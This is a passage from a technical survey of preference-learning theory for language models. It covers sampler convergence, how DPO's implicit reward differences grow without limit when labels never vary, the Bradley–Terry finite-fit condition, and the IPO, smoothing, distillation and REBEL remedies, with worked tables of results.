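The constants in the two bounds come from the squared terms. The second derivative of the logistic function is never larger than 0.097 in size. With reward guidance, the smallest relevant slope is $\sigma'(1)$, which is above 0.196, so each new error is at most half the square of the largest old one. With policy guidance, implicit differences may reach 1.388, where the slope is only about 0.16, and the factor rises to 0.611. After $T$ steps, the largest errors are therefore at most

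$$0.5^{2^T-1} \ \text{(reward-guided)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.611^{2^T-1} \ \text{(policy-guided)}.$$

This is quadratic convergence, in which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

| Steps | Uniform bound | Reward-guided bound | Policy-guided bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.125 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0078 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

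These are worst-case guarantees for any set of rewards between 0 and 1. In the three-answer example, the updates give much smaller errors, which also rank in a different order.

| Steps | Uniform error | Reward-guided error | Policy-guided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.00000007 |

The uniform and policy-guided samplers take the same first step because all implicit differences start at zero, which makes every inverse slope 4. Their bounds differ after one step only because the proofs use different approximations. The reward-guided sampler starts worse because it uses slopes at the true differences, where the curve is flatter than it is on average between zero and those differences, so it overshoots and gives an implicit difference of 1.136 between A and C. Knowing the true rewards is no advantage in this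 example, even though the reward-guided sampler has the better guarantee.

### What changes when rewards differ by more than 1

The two-answer case shows how much the results rely on the narrow range of rewards. With two answers, the policy-guided update of the implicit difference is

$$b \;\leftarrow\; b + \frac{\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)}{\sigma'(b)},$$

which is Newton's method for solving $\sigma(b) = \sigma(a)$. The uniform sampler replaces the division by $\sigma'(b)$ with multiplication by 4.

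Suppose the true difference is 6. Starting from zero, the policy-guided update reaches 5.93 in six steps. Uniform sampling needs roughly 240 steps to come within 0.1 of the true value, because each step removes only about 1% of the error once the implicit difference is close to 6. Convergence is still linear, but the constant factor is close to 1. The published factor of $2 - 8m$ is larger than 1 once differences can exceed about 1.76, so it no longer guarantees convergence.

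Reward guidance does badly here. Its first step takes the implicit difference from zero to about 202, and the difference then falls by only about 1 per step. Newton's method has a similar weakness when it starts too high. If the true difference is 1 and the implicit one is 8, the next policy-guided step takes the implicit difference to about −793. A policy that starts at the reference and follows exact gradients on two answers never gets into this position, but one with noisy gradients can.

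### Noisy gradients

In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a limited number of labelled pairs. Shi and colleagues model this estimate as the exact gradient plus noise whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. They scale the noise so that its size $s$ is effectively the random error that one step adds to an answer's implicit reward. If $s$ is below 1/576, the reward-guided sampler reduces the root-mean-square difference error on every pair to at most $14s$ in about $\log_2(1/s)$ steps. With $s = 0.001$, nine steps are enough to reduce the error to at most 0.014.

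The policy-guided sampler has the same guarantee, but only with a rejection rule that limits the influence of large implicit differences. When a draw from its likely-winner and likely-loser distributions produces a pair with an implicit difference of size $\psi > 1$, the rule keeps that pair with probability

$$\frac{e + e^{-1}}{e^{\psi} + e^{-\psi}}.$$

At $\psi = 3$, this is about 15%. The rule caps each pair's weight at its value at a difference of 1, so noise that pushes an implicit difference too high can't produce the enormous correction seen with Newton's method.

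Uniform sampling has no such guarantee, because its convergence proof needs a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function. Noise can push the implicit reward differences into the flat part of the function, where that bound fails. Shi and colleagues describe this as a sign of instability, but they leave open whether noisy uniform sampling converges more slowly.

The condition on the noise is hard to meet. If each step estimates the gradient from single labels on randomly drawn pairs, a noise scale below 1/576 requires more than a million labels per step, even with three answers. This is partly because the step size is large enough to remove nearly all the error at once, so the noise in each estimate goes directly into the rewards. Smaller steps would average the noise over time, but the theorems do not cover them.

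### Updating one pair at a time

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, instead analyze updating the policy on a single pair at each step. They compare choosing the next pair uniformly at random with always choosing the pair with the largest difference error, and measure progress by the root-mean-square difference error over all pairs.

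The proof tracks the quantity $\xi_y = \beta\theta_y - r(y)$, which is the same for all answers at the optimum when the reference policy is uniform. Its variance across answers, $V$, is half the mean squared error in the learned reward differences. An update on one pair moves the two values of $\xi$ by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their average stays fixed. With the best step size for that pair, both values become equal to that average, so the error on the pair becomes zero. $V$ then falls by $\delta^2/(2n)$, where $\delta$ is the pair's error before the update.

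A randomly chosen pair has an average squared error of $2V$, so uniform sampling multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/n$ at each step. The largest squared error is at least $4V$, so choosing that pair multiplies the variance by at most $1 - 2/n$. For more than two answers, choosing the pair with the largest error therefore takes less than half as many steps to reach a given error. With ten answers, by these formulas, uniform sampling halves the root-mean-square error in about 13 steps, and choosing the largest error does so in about six.

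Huang and colleagues simulated ten answers, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.1. Uniform sampling took about six times as many steps as choosing the pair with the largest error, a much bigger gap than the theorem guarantees. Both rules converged linearly, whereas the mixed samplers, which correct all pairs together, converge quadratically.

Only the choice of pairs is random in this analysis. Each update uses the true label probability for the chosen pair, as though many raters had judged it, so there is no label noise. The best step size also depends on the true reward difference, although the simulation used a fixed step size of $4/\beta^2$. The rule that picks the pair with the largest error needs the true rewards too, as does the reward-guided sampler.

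Linear convergence also extends beyond tabular policies. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. For gradient descent on a fixed dataset of $N$ comparisons, they bound the part of the policy's shortfall in reward that is due to stopping after $t$ steps by a constant times

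$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{N}\right)^t.$$

The guaranteed factor approaches 1 as the dataset grows, so the bound is weak for large datasets. It also applies to the policy's average reward, not to the error in each pair's reward difference. In the log-linear case, Shi and colleagues note that training can use just a small set of answers if their feature vectors span the feature space. This suggests a way to extend their results to large answer spaces, but they have not proved convergence rates for this approach.

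### How difference errors affect the policy's performance

Shi and colleagues connect the difference error to RLHF's penalised objective. Let $V^*$ be its value at the optimal policy and $V^\pi$ its value at the current policy $\pi$. Their performance-difference lemma states that

$$V^* - V^\pi \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi}\,[\delta(y,y')] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi}\,[\delta(y,y')].$$

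The average on the right is over pairs of answers, one drawn from the optimal policy and the other from the current one. If every difference error is at most 0.01, the policy's shortfall is also at most 0.01.

The lemma follows from the formula for the optimal policy. An answer's true reward minus its implicit reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi)$ plus a constant. The average of this quantity under $\pi^*$ minus its average under $\pi$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is the average difference error. The shortfall is only the second term. Near the optimum the two divergences are almost equal, so the bound is about twice the shortfall. For the earlier three-answer policy with all differences halved, the bound is 0.045 and the shortfall is 0.022.

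The average gives little weight to pairs that include rare answers, so a policy can perform well even if its reward differences for those pairs are wrong. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues argue that a practical sampler should concentrate on answers that the current or the optimal policy is likely to give. Covering all answers equally would be impossible for a language model, since almost every possible text is useless.

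### Simulations and a language-model test

Shi and colleagues measured the difference error directly in simulations with 20 answers, rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution and beta set to 3. They summed the size of the error over all pairs of answers and compared the three samplers, running 100 steps with exact gradients and 3,000 with noisy ones. With exact gradients, the mixed samplers reduced the error much faster than uniform sampling until they reached the limits of floating-point precision. Their advantage was smaller but still visible with noisy gradients.

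These runs go beyond the conditions of the theorems, since the best and worst of 20 standard normal rewards typically differ by about 3.7 and the proofs allow a difference of at most 1. The mixed samplers' advantage therefore does not seem to depend on the narrow reward range, at least with these settings. In further runs, the likely-winner and likely-loser pairs contributed more to the speed than the uniform pairs, but they gave no stable advantage on their own.

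Shi and colleagues adapted the policy-guided sampler to answers generated by language models. Some pairs consist of two answers from the current policy. In the others, one answer comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which favours answers that training has made more likely. The other comes from a distribution proportional to $\pi^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$, which lies between the current and reference policies. The sampler approximates these distributions by combining the two models' scores for each next token.

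The main test used prompts from Safe-RLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the reference policy. A second test used a 3-billion-parameter model and Iterative-Prompt, a general set of prompts. Each test had 10,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. An existing reward model, which the paper calls the gold reward model, supplied the "true" rewards. The label probabilities were the logistic function of its score differences multiplied by a constant, so the labels followed a Bradley–Terry model by construction.

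The table gives the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained model's response above the reference model's after three rounds of training.

| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid GSHF | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Policy-guided mixture | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Vanilla DPO draws both answers from the reference policy, and on-policy DPO draws both from the current one. Hybrid GSHF, an earlier method, draws one from each. On Safe-RLHF, the policy-guided mixture beats vanilla DPO by 7.4 percentage points, but on-policy DPO alone beats it by 5.0. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixture leads on-policy DPO by 0.9 points, which is less than the mixture's standard deviation of 1.7 over three runs.

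The theory of mixed samplers doesn't explain most of the gain over vanilla DPO. The paper classifies both vanilla and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling, and they differ only in which answers they concentrate on. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) separately finds that the number of rounds on-policy DPO needs to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$ grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while DPO on a fixed dataset needs an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

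The settings of the language-model test also depart from the theory. For the reward scales used, the approximate formula gives a share of likely-winner and likely-loser pairs of about 96% on Safe-RLHF and 61% on Iterative-Prompt, but the experiments used 70% and 100%. Shi and colleagues say they did not tune these settings extensively. Because the Iterative-Prompt experiment used 100%, it left out the pairs that come entirely from the current policy, even though the simulations had found that likely-winner and likely-loser pairs alone gave no stable advantage.

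Most importantly, these win rates are based on the gold reward model's scores and don't measure the difference error. The experiment could have measured that error, since the gold reward model supplies the true differences and the policy supplies the implicit ones, but the published results include only average rewards, win rates and KL divergences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reward model scores are not enough to evaluate the trained models, and say that limited resources kept them from running open benchmarks.

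### Choosing pairs by an estimate of their error

Huang and colleagues turned their one-pair analysis into a way of selecting training data. Ideally, they would measure the size of the difference error, but the true rewards are unknown, so they use a reward model's scores instead. This substitution can favour mislabelled pairs. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the right one, which produced an apparent error of 11.7. Their final measure, alignment potential, is the size of the reward model's difference minus the size of the implicit difference. For this pair it is 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

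They selected the top 40% of pairs from existing datasets by this measure and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%, and those on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, were 4.7 and 7.1 points higher. Most of these runs used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, but the new measure also did better in a test with DPO on Gemma.

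In the selection step, Huang and colleagues use the log-probability of an answer divided by its length, because DPO's implicit reward is zero for every answer before training. This measure is therefore a rough guide to which pairs are worth training on, and the results do not show whether training on the selected pairs brings DPO's reward differences closer to the true ones.

Their datasets also lack the variation in labels needed for a finite reward difference, because the answer that the reward model scores higher is always labeled as preferred, even when the scores are close.

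## Pairs whose label never varies

The convergence results for gradient descent use true label probabilities, as though many raters had judged every pair. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. For an isolated pair with one label, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, so the implicit difference keeps growing in the winner's favour for as long as training runs. Its final value depends on the length of the run and the optimiser, and the true difference affects it only through which answer won.

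### One label per pair

For a pair with a single label, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(b)$, where $b$ is the implicit reward difference in favour of the labelled winner. The loss falls to 0.049 at $b=3$ and 0.0025 at $b=6$, but never reaches zero.

Collecting a few more labels per pair often doesn't help, because the labels still all agree. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, three labels all agree with probability 0.52, and ten with probability 0.11. Unanimous labels are more likely when the true reward difference is larger. At a difference of 6, 100 labels all agree with probability 0.78.

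*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version for datasets in which no answer appears in more than one pair and the policy has one parameter per answer. Minimising the DPO loss then drives the implicit difference on every pair to infinity, for any beta. This only requires the rejected answers' probabilities to go to zero while the preferred answers keep some probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can end up on answers that are not in the dataset.

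Fisch and colleagues think this setting is close to practice, because language models have far more parameters than there are labelled pairs. But a language model shares its parameters between answers, so labels on similar pairs can act partly like repeated labels on one pair.

### Why beta stops restraining the policy

Beta is supposed to keep the policy near the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that it loses this effect when labels never vary. Suppose that raters always prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward difference, and the formula for the optimal policy then gives

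$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}\, e^{-[r(A)-r(B)]/\beta} = 0$$

for every beta. The penalty can't prevent this because it is bounded. Moving all the probability to A costs $\beta\log[1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)]$, which is $0.693\beta$ if the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, and an infinite reward outweighs any such cost.

Beta still affects how far the probabilities have moved at any given point in training. If A and B start out equally probable, an implicit difference of 6 makes B 0.0025 times as probable as A when beta is 1, but 0.55 times as probable when beta is 10. A larger beta therefore delays the collapse, but the implicit difference keeps growing, so B's probability still goes to zero.

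Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. They write preference learning as maximising an increasing function of the preference probability $p$, minus the KL penalty, and show that DPO corresponds to the function $\log[p/(1-p)]$ when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to this function, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, and the function is infinite at $p=1$.

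An RLHF reward model trained on the same labels has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because it has a separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and people regularise that model. The regularisation keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy.

They tested the argument on three answers with one label per pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all its probability on A at every penalty strength they tried. They also report that DPO removes an answer that never wins. The dataset they print for that test contains only two opposite labels on A and B, so the loss doesn't involve C. The claim does hold for an answer that appears in the data and always loses.

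### The condition for a finite fit

A pair whose label never varies can still have a finite fitted difference if other comparisons limit it. Lester Ford gave the classical condition in 1957, and David Hunter restated it in 2004. The labels on a prompt form a graph of its answers, with an arrow from the winner to the loser for each label. A finite and unique Bradley–Terry fit exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from any answer to any other.

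To see why the condition is necessary, suppose some answer can't reach all the others by following the arrows. The answers then split into two groups, and no answer in the lower group ever beat one in the upper group. Raising every reward in the upper group by the same amount doesn't change the loss on comparisons within either group, but it reduces the loss on every comparison between them, so no finite increase is best. If the data contain no comparisons between the groups, the increase doesn't change the loss at all, and the fit isn't unique.

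Strong connectivity is also sufficient for a finite minimum to exist. If rewards in a strongly connected graph move apart without limit, at least one label favours an answer whose reward falls further and further below the rejected answer's, and the loss on that label grows without limit. The minimum is unique up to a constant added to every reward, because the loss is strictly convex in the reward differences.

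Three answers are enough to show the possibilities.

| Labels | Strongly connected | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | No | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| The same, plus B over A | No | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| The same three, plus C over A | Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a single upset makes every difference finite, including those for the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), whose own labels don't vary. The second row also has an upset, but C still never wins, so C's reward falls without limit.

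A finite fit can be inaccurate. The values in the third row come from four labels, and another four from the same raters could give very different values. With unlimited labels and finite true differences, every compared pair has arrows in both directions, so the graph only needs to be connected to meet the condition. The prompts that Hu and colleagues describe, with two answers and one label each, can't meet it because their graphs have only one arrow.

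### How the implicit difference grows

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive an equation for how a single pair changes during training. Let $M$ be the policy's log-probability margin minus the reference policy's, so that the implicit reward difference is $b=\beta M$. For a policy with two answers, and with very small gradient steps, the equation is

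$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta M),$$

where a constant that depends on the learning rate has been absorbed into the unit of time. The right-hand side shrinks as the margin grows but is always positive, so the margin never stops growing.

Multiplying by beta gives $db/dt = \beta^2\sigma(-b)$. Starting from the reference policy, where $b=0$, the exact solution satisfies

$$e^{b} + b = \beta^2 t + 1.$$

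When $b$ is large, the exponential dominates and $b$ is close to $\log(\beta^2 t)$. The implicit difference reaches 1 when $\beta^2 t$ is 2.7, 3 at 22, 6 at 408 and 9 at about 8,100. Eventually, increasing the difference by 1 takes about 2.7 times as much total training.

The true reward difference doesn't appear in this equation, so two isolated pairs with true differences of 0.1 and 5 follow the same path if the better answer wins the single label in both. Stopping early keeps their implicit differences finite, but they are still equal to each other.

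### Label frequencies determine the size

The result changes if a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, with $e$ between 0 and one half. Xu and colleagues average the equation over correct and flipped labels:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \beta\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(-\beta M) - e\,\sigma(\beta M)\big] = \beta\big[(1-e) - \sigma(\beta M)\big].$$

The last bracket is the same gap between actual and predicted label shares that drives gradient descent with unlimited labels. Growth stops when the two shares are equal, at

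$$M^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-e}{e}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b^* = \beta M^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Xu and colleagues call the change from unlimited to limited growth a phase transition and describe label noise as implicit regularisation. In reward units, beta cancels and $b^*$ is the log-odds of the labels, which is the Bradley–Terry difference. If the worse answer wins 26.9% of the time because raters really disagree that often, the fixed point is 1, the true difference.

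Flipping labels at random can't be used to find the size of a true difference, because the flip rate is the same for every pair. For a pair with a true difference of 1, flipping 10% of labels reduces the better answer's share of wins from 73.1% to 68.5%, and the fitted difference falls to 0.78. Every pair whose original labels never vary gets a fitted difference of 2.2, regardless of its true difference.

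The averaging also requires labels to vary within a pair. If each pair has one label and some of those labels are permanently wrong, training a tabular policy on isolated pairs drives each difference towards plus or minus infinity, and no fixed point exists. Xu and colleagues don't say whether their experiments redraw the label flips during training.

### Margins measured in language models

Xu and colleagues tested the fixed point by training the language model Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 mathematics problems, with beta at 0.1. The table compares the final margins with the formula's predictions. The last two columns are in reward units, with the margins treated as changes from the reference policy, as in the theory.

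| Flip rate | Measured margin | Formula | Measured ÷ formula | Implicit difference | Log-odds of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,041 | No limit | – | 104.1 | Infinite |
| 0.05 | 114 | 29.4 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 13.9 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 1.39 |

The margins fall as the flip rate rises, as the theory predicts, but they are about four times too large. To account for this, Xu and colleagues divide beta in the formula by 4.4, a factor they fitted to the run without flips. The formula then roughly matches the other runs, but the implicit rewards are still wrong. With 10% of labels flipped, the implicit difference is 9.7, which predicts about one upset in 16,000 labels.

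The factor varies between datasets, so it can't be used to correct the rewards in other models. At a flip rate of 0.1, the formula always gives 22, but the measured margin was 44 on a larger set of mathematics problems, 41 on grade-school arithmetic, 46 on programming tasks and 8.8 on 30 competition problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy shrinks as datasets grow, but the factor was about 2 on the programming set, which had only 374 problems.

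The theory of a single pair can't explain the factor either. Speeding up or slowing down the equation changes how quickly the margin reaches its fixed point but doesn't move that point. Xu and colleagues attribute the shift to interactions between pairs that share parameters, which they can describe but not predict.

Without flips, the implicit difference also grows faster than the equation predicts. Under the equation, a difference of 104 would require $\beta^2 t$ to be about $10^{45}$, far beyond any ordinary training run. A likely reason is the Adam optimiser, which divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients and can therefore keep taking large steps as the gradients shrink. Xu and colleagues accept that Adam changes the rate of growth, and claim only that DPO's margin has no limit. Their runs on seven models ended with margins between 204 and 1,540, which is consistent with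 this claim, although no finite run can prove it.

These margins also vary between runs. Four runs without flipped labels, identical except for the random seed, ended at 152, 348, 785 and 2,219. The lowest is not far above the 114 measured with 5% of labels flipped, so the size of the drop from 1,041 to 114 depends partly on which run without flips is used for comparison.

Xu and colleagues separately tested label smoothing, which treats every label as if it had a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. They added it to SimPO and trained another eight-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margin fell from 1,605 to 341, whereas the formula gives margins of 46 and 14 at those two values. They describe the measured margins as 25 to 35 times those given by the formula, but the values they list give ratios of about 21 to 36.

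They attribute this gap to the dataset's size, but by their own account, larger datasets should bring the factor closer to 1. A simpler explanation may be that the comparison mixes two different quantities. SimPO's loss uses log-probabilities averaged over an answer's tokens, but the reported margins are probably totals for whole answers, since an average difference of several hundred per token is hardly possible.

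These experiments support the conclusion that more variation in the labels leads to smaller implicit reward differences in real networks. However, the sizes of those differences can't be read as log-odds, even when a known flip rate determines what the log-odds should be.

### IPO has a finite target of a different size

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds in their general objective with the preference probability itself. On a labelled pair, the loss is

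$$\left(M - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the margin relative to the reference policy, as before, and $\tau$ plays the role of beta. The loss has a minimum at a finite margin, so the penalty keeps its effect even when labels never vary. With two equally likely answers in the reference policy and A always preferred, IPO's optimum gives A a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. This approaches one half as $\tau$ grows.

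If the first answer in an isolated pair wins a share $p$ of the labels, the average loss is $p\,(M-\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2 + (1-p)(M+\tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$M = \frac{p-\tfrac12}{\tau}.$$

Multiplying by $\tau$ gives an implicit reward difference of $p-\tfrac12$, which can't exceed one half.

| True difference | Share of wins | IPO's implicit difference |
|---|---|---|
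| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.453 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.498 |

For small true differences, IPO's value is about a quarter of the Bradley–Terry one, and rescaling would nearly correct it. Larger differences are compressed so much that 3 and 6 give almost the same value. Someone who knew $p$ exactly could convert it back into log-odds, but near the upper end a tiny error in the learned value would produce a large error in the log-odds.

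When pairs are connected, IPO's target also depends on which comparisons the dataset includes. With independently drawn answers and unlimited labels, each implicit difference equals the difference between two answers' average win rates against the answers in the data. Fisch and colleagues show that, with one label per pair, adding a label that agrees with the others can shrink a margin. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO sets the margin between A and C to $1/\tau$, but adding a label in which A beats C reduces it to $2/(3\tau)$.

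In trained models, IPO's margin stays near its target. Xu and colleagues varied $\tau$ to set target margins of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, and measured margins of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9, an average error of 33%. IPO's margin is therefore more predictable than DPO's in these runs, but its target is not the true reward difference.

### Smoothing gives every pair the same size

Label smoothing keeps DPO's logistic loss but gives each label a small weight in the opposite direction:

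$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(b) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-b).$$

For a pair with one label, the loss is lowest when the learned difference is $b = \log[(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon]$, which is 2.94 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Pairs with true differences of 0.1 and 5 both get this value. If the label happens to favour the worse answer, the learned difference is −2.94.

Fisch and colleagues analyse another way to keep DPO's implicit differences finite, by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. In their simplified calculation for a single pair, the implicit difference at the optimum is $\log(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the DPO loss relative to the penalty. This value is also the same for every pair.

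When isolated pairs have only one label each, no loss that uses only the labels can recover the sizes of their true reward differences, because it must treat all such pairs the same way whatever those differences are. Recovering the sizes requires additional information, such as repeated labels, ratings, or labels on similar pairs.

Smoothing may still improve a model's answers. When Xu and colleagues added it to SimPO, accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points across three models. But smoothed DPO scored an average of 1.0 point below ordinary DPO.

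### Taking the sizes from a reward model

A separate reward model can supply a different finite target for each pair. Fisch and colleagues train one on the preference data and then fit the policy's implicit differences to its score differences. Writing $r_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ for the reward model's score, their distillation loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{tgt}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{tgt}}(x,y') - [\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

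If the reward model gave the true rewards, this would be the mean squared difference error. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising it over all policies then gives the optimal policy for the penalised objective, if the rewards are finite, the reference policy gives every answer some probability, and the training pairs cover all prompts and answers. The labels don't need to follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs used for distillation can be unlabelled.

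With an imperfect reward model, the error in the policy's reward difference combines the reward model's own error with the error left after fitting the policy to it. Distillation can remove only the second. If a sufficiently flexible reward model is trained on the same isolated labels, its loss also keeps falling as the reward difference grows without limit, so its scores stay finite only because of regularisation, early stopping or the pooling of similar pairs that it cannot treat separately. Pooling can provide real information about the size of the true difference, while regularisation and early stopping mostly set an arbitrary scale.

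Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later scored the trained policies. They selected 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When that share was at most half, contrary to the oracle's preference for longer summaries, all the distilled policies scored higher than DPO and IPO. The best results in this range generally came from distilling five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. On helpfulness data without an added bias, a policy distilled from one reward model and a DPO policy each won 48.2% of their direct comparisons.

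These results show that distillation can make a policy less sensitive to biased data. The evaluation uses average oracle scores and win rates, which don't measure how accurate the reward differences are.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use almost the same squared loss in an online algorithm. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ generates at least one answer of each pair, a reward model scores both, and the next policy minimises

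$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^2.$$

Here $1/\eta$ plays the role of beta, and the policy from the previous round replaces the fixed reference policy. If every regression were exact, each round would multiply the answers' probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescale them. After $T$ rounds, the policy would be proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{T\eta r}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. Computing implicit rewards against $\pi_0$ would therefore require a beta of $1/(T\eta)$. Using $1/\eta$ after three rounds would make every reward difference three times its true size.

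Exact regression on every pair is unrealistic for a language model, so Gao and colleagues assume a small mean squared error on pairs drawn from the training distribution and use this to bound the policy's shortfall in reward. They stress that a small average error doesn't imply a small error on each pair.

Their experiments compare REBEL with iterative DPO, which also trains on new answers scored by a reward model but uses only which answer scored higher. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's output to human-written summaries 55.1% of the time with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 70.2% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one, compared with 47.2% and 63.1% for iterative DPO. REBEL's policies had also moved slightly further from the initial model, but the results suggest that discarding the sizes of the reward differences leads to worse summaries.

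A well-tuned REBEL run can produce good answers even when the reward model's scale is wrong. Doubling all of the reward model's scores leaves its ranking of answers unchanged but doubles every difference that REBEL is trained to match. Halving $\eta$ then gives exactly the same policy.

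## Limited data and answers that are rarely compared

When the labels for a pair of answers disagree, the estimated reward difference is finite, but it is noisy if there are few labels. This noise shrinks predictably as raters compare the pair more often. Answers that raters rarely or never compare are a bigger problem, because a policy can fit every label and still give these answers far too much probability.

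### One pair with many labels

Suppose that raters label a single pair $n$ times and that the better answer wins each time with probability $p=\sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the true reward difference. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit difference equals the log-odds of the observed share of wins. That share has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a small change in it changes the log-odds by $1/[p(1-p)]$ times as much. The standard error of the learned difference is therefore approximately

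$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

| True difference | Standard error with 100 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 | Chance that 100 labels all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 400 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 952 | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5,662 | 16% |
| 6 | 2.01 | 40,543 | 78% |

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the logistic function at $a$. This slope is small when the difference is large, which makes large differences hard to estimate and also means that errors in them barely affect the loss. Once the difference is large, each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many labels for the same precision. At a difference of 6, the standard error for 100 labels is of little use because most samples of that size give no finite estimate.

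Beta does not affect this standard error, but the same error distorts the policy's probabilities more when beta is small. Errors also accumulate when two answers are connected only through a chain of comparisons. If the chain has five links, each with 100 labels and a true reward difference near zero, the estimated difference between the first and last answers has a standard error of 0.45.

### An error bound for a whole dataset

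Most datasets have many pairs with few labels each, and the policy has to pool them. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give an error bound for this case. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the optimal policy belongs to a finite class $\Pi$. Training considers only policies whose implicit differences lie between $-R$ and $R$. With the constant from their proofs, $N$ comparisons then guarantee, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, that

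$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\delta(y,y')^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{32\,R^2 e^{4R}\,\log(|\Pi|/\alpha)}{N}.$$

The proof starts from a standard result for maximum likelihood, which bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted label probabilities and the true ones. This distance is the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities, and its average over the data is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\alpha)/N$. The proof then converts label probabilities into reward differences. Because the logistic function is nearly flat at large differences, this conversion multiplies the bound by $16R^2e^{4R}$.

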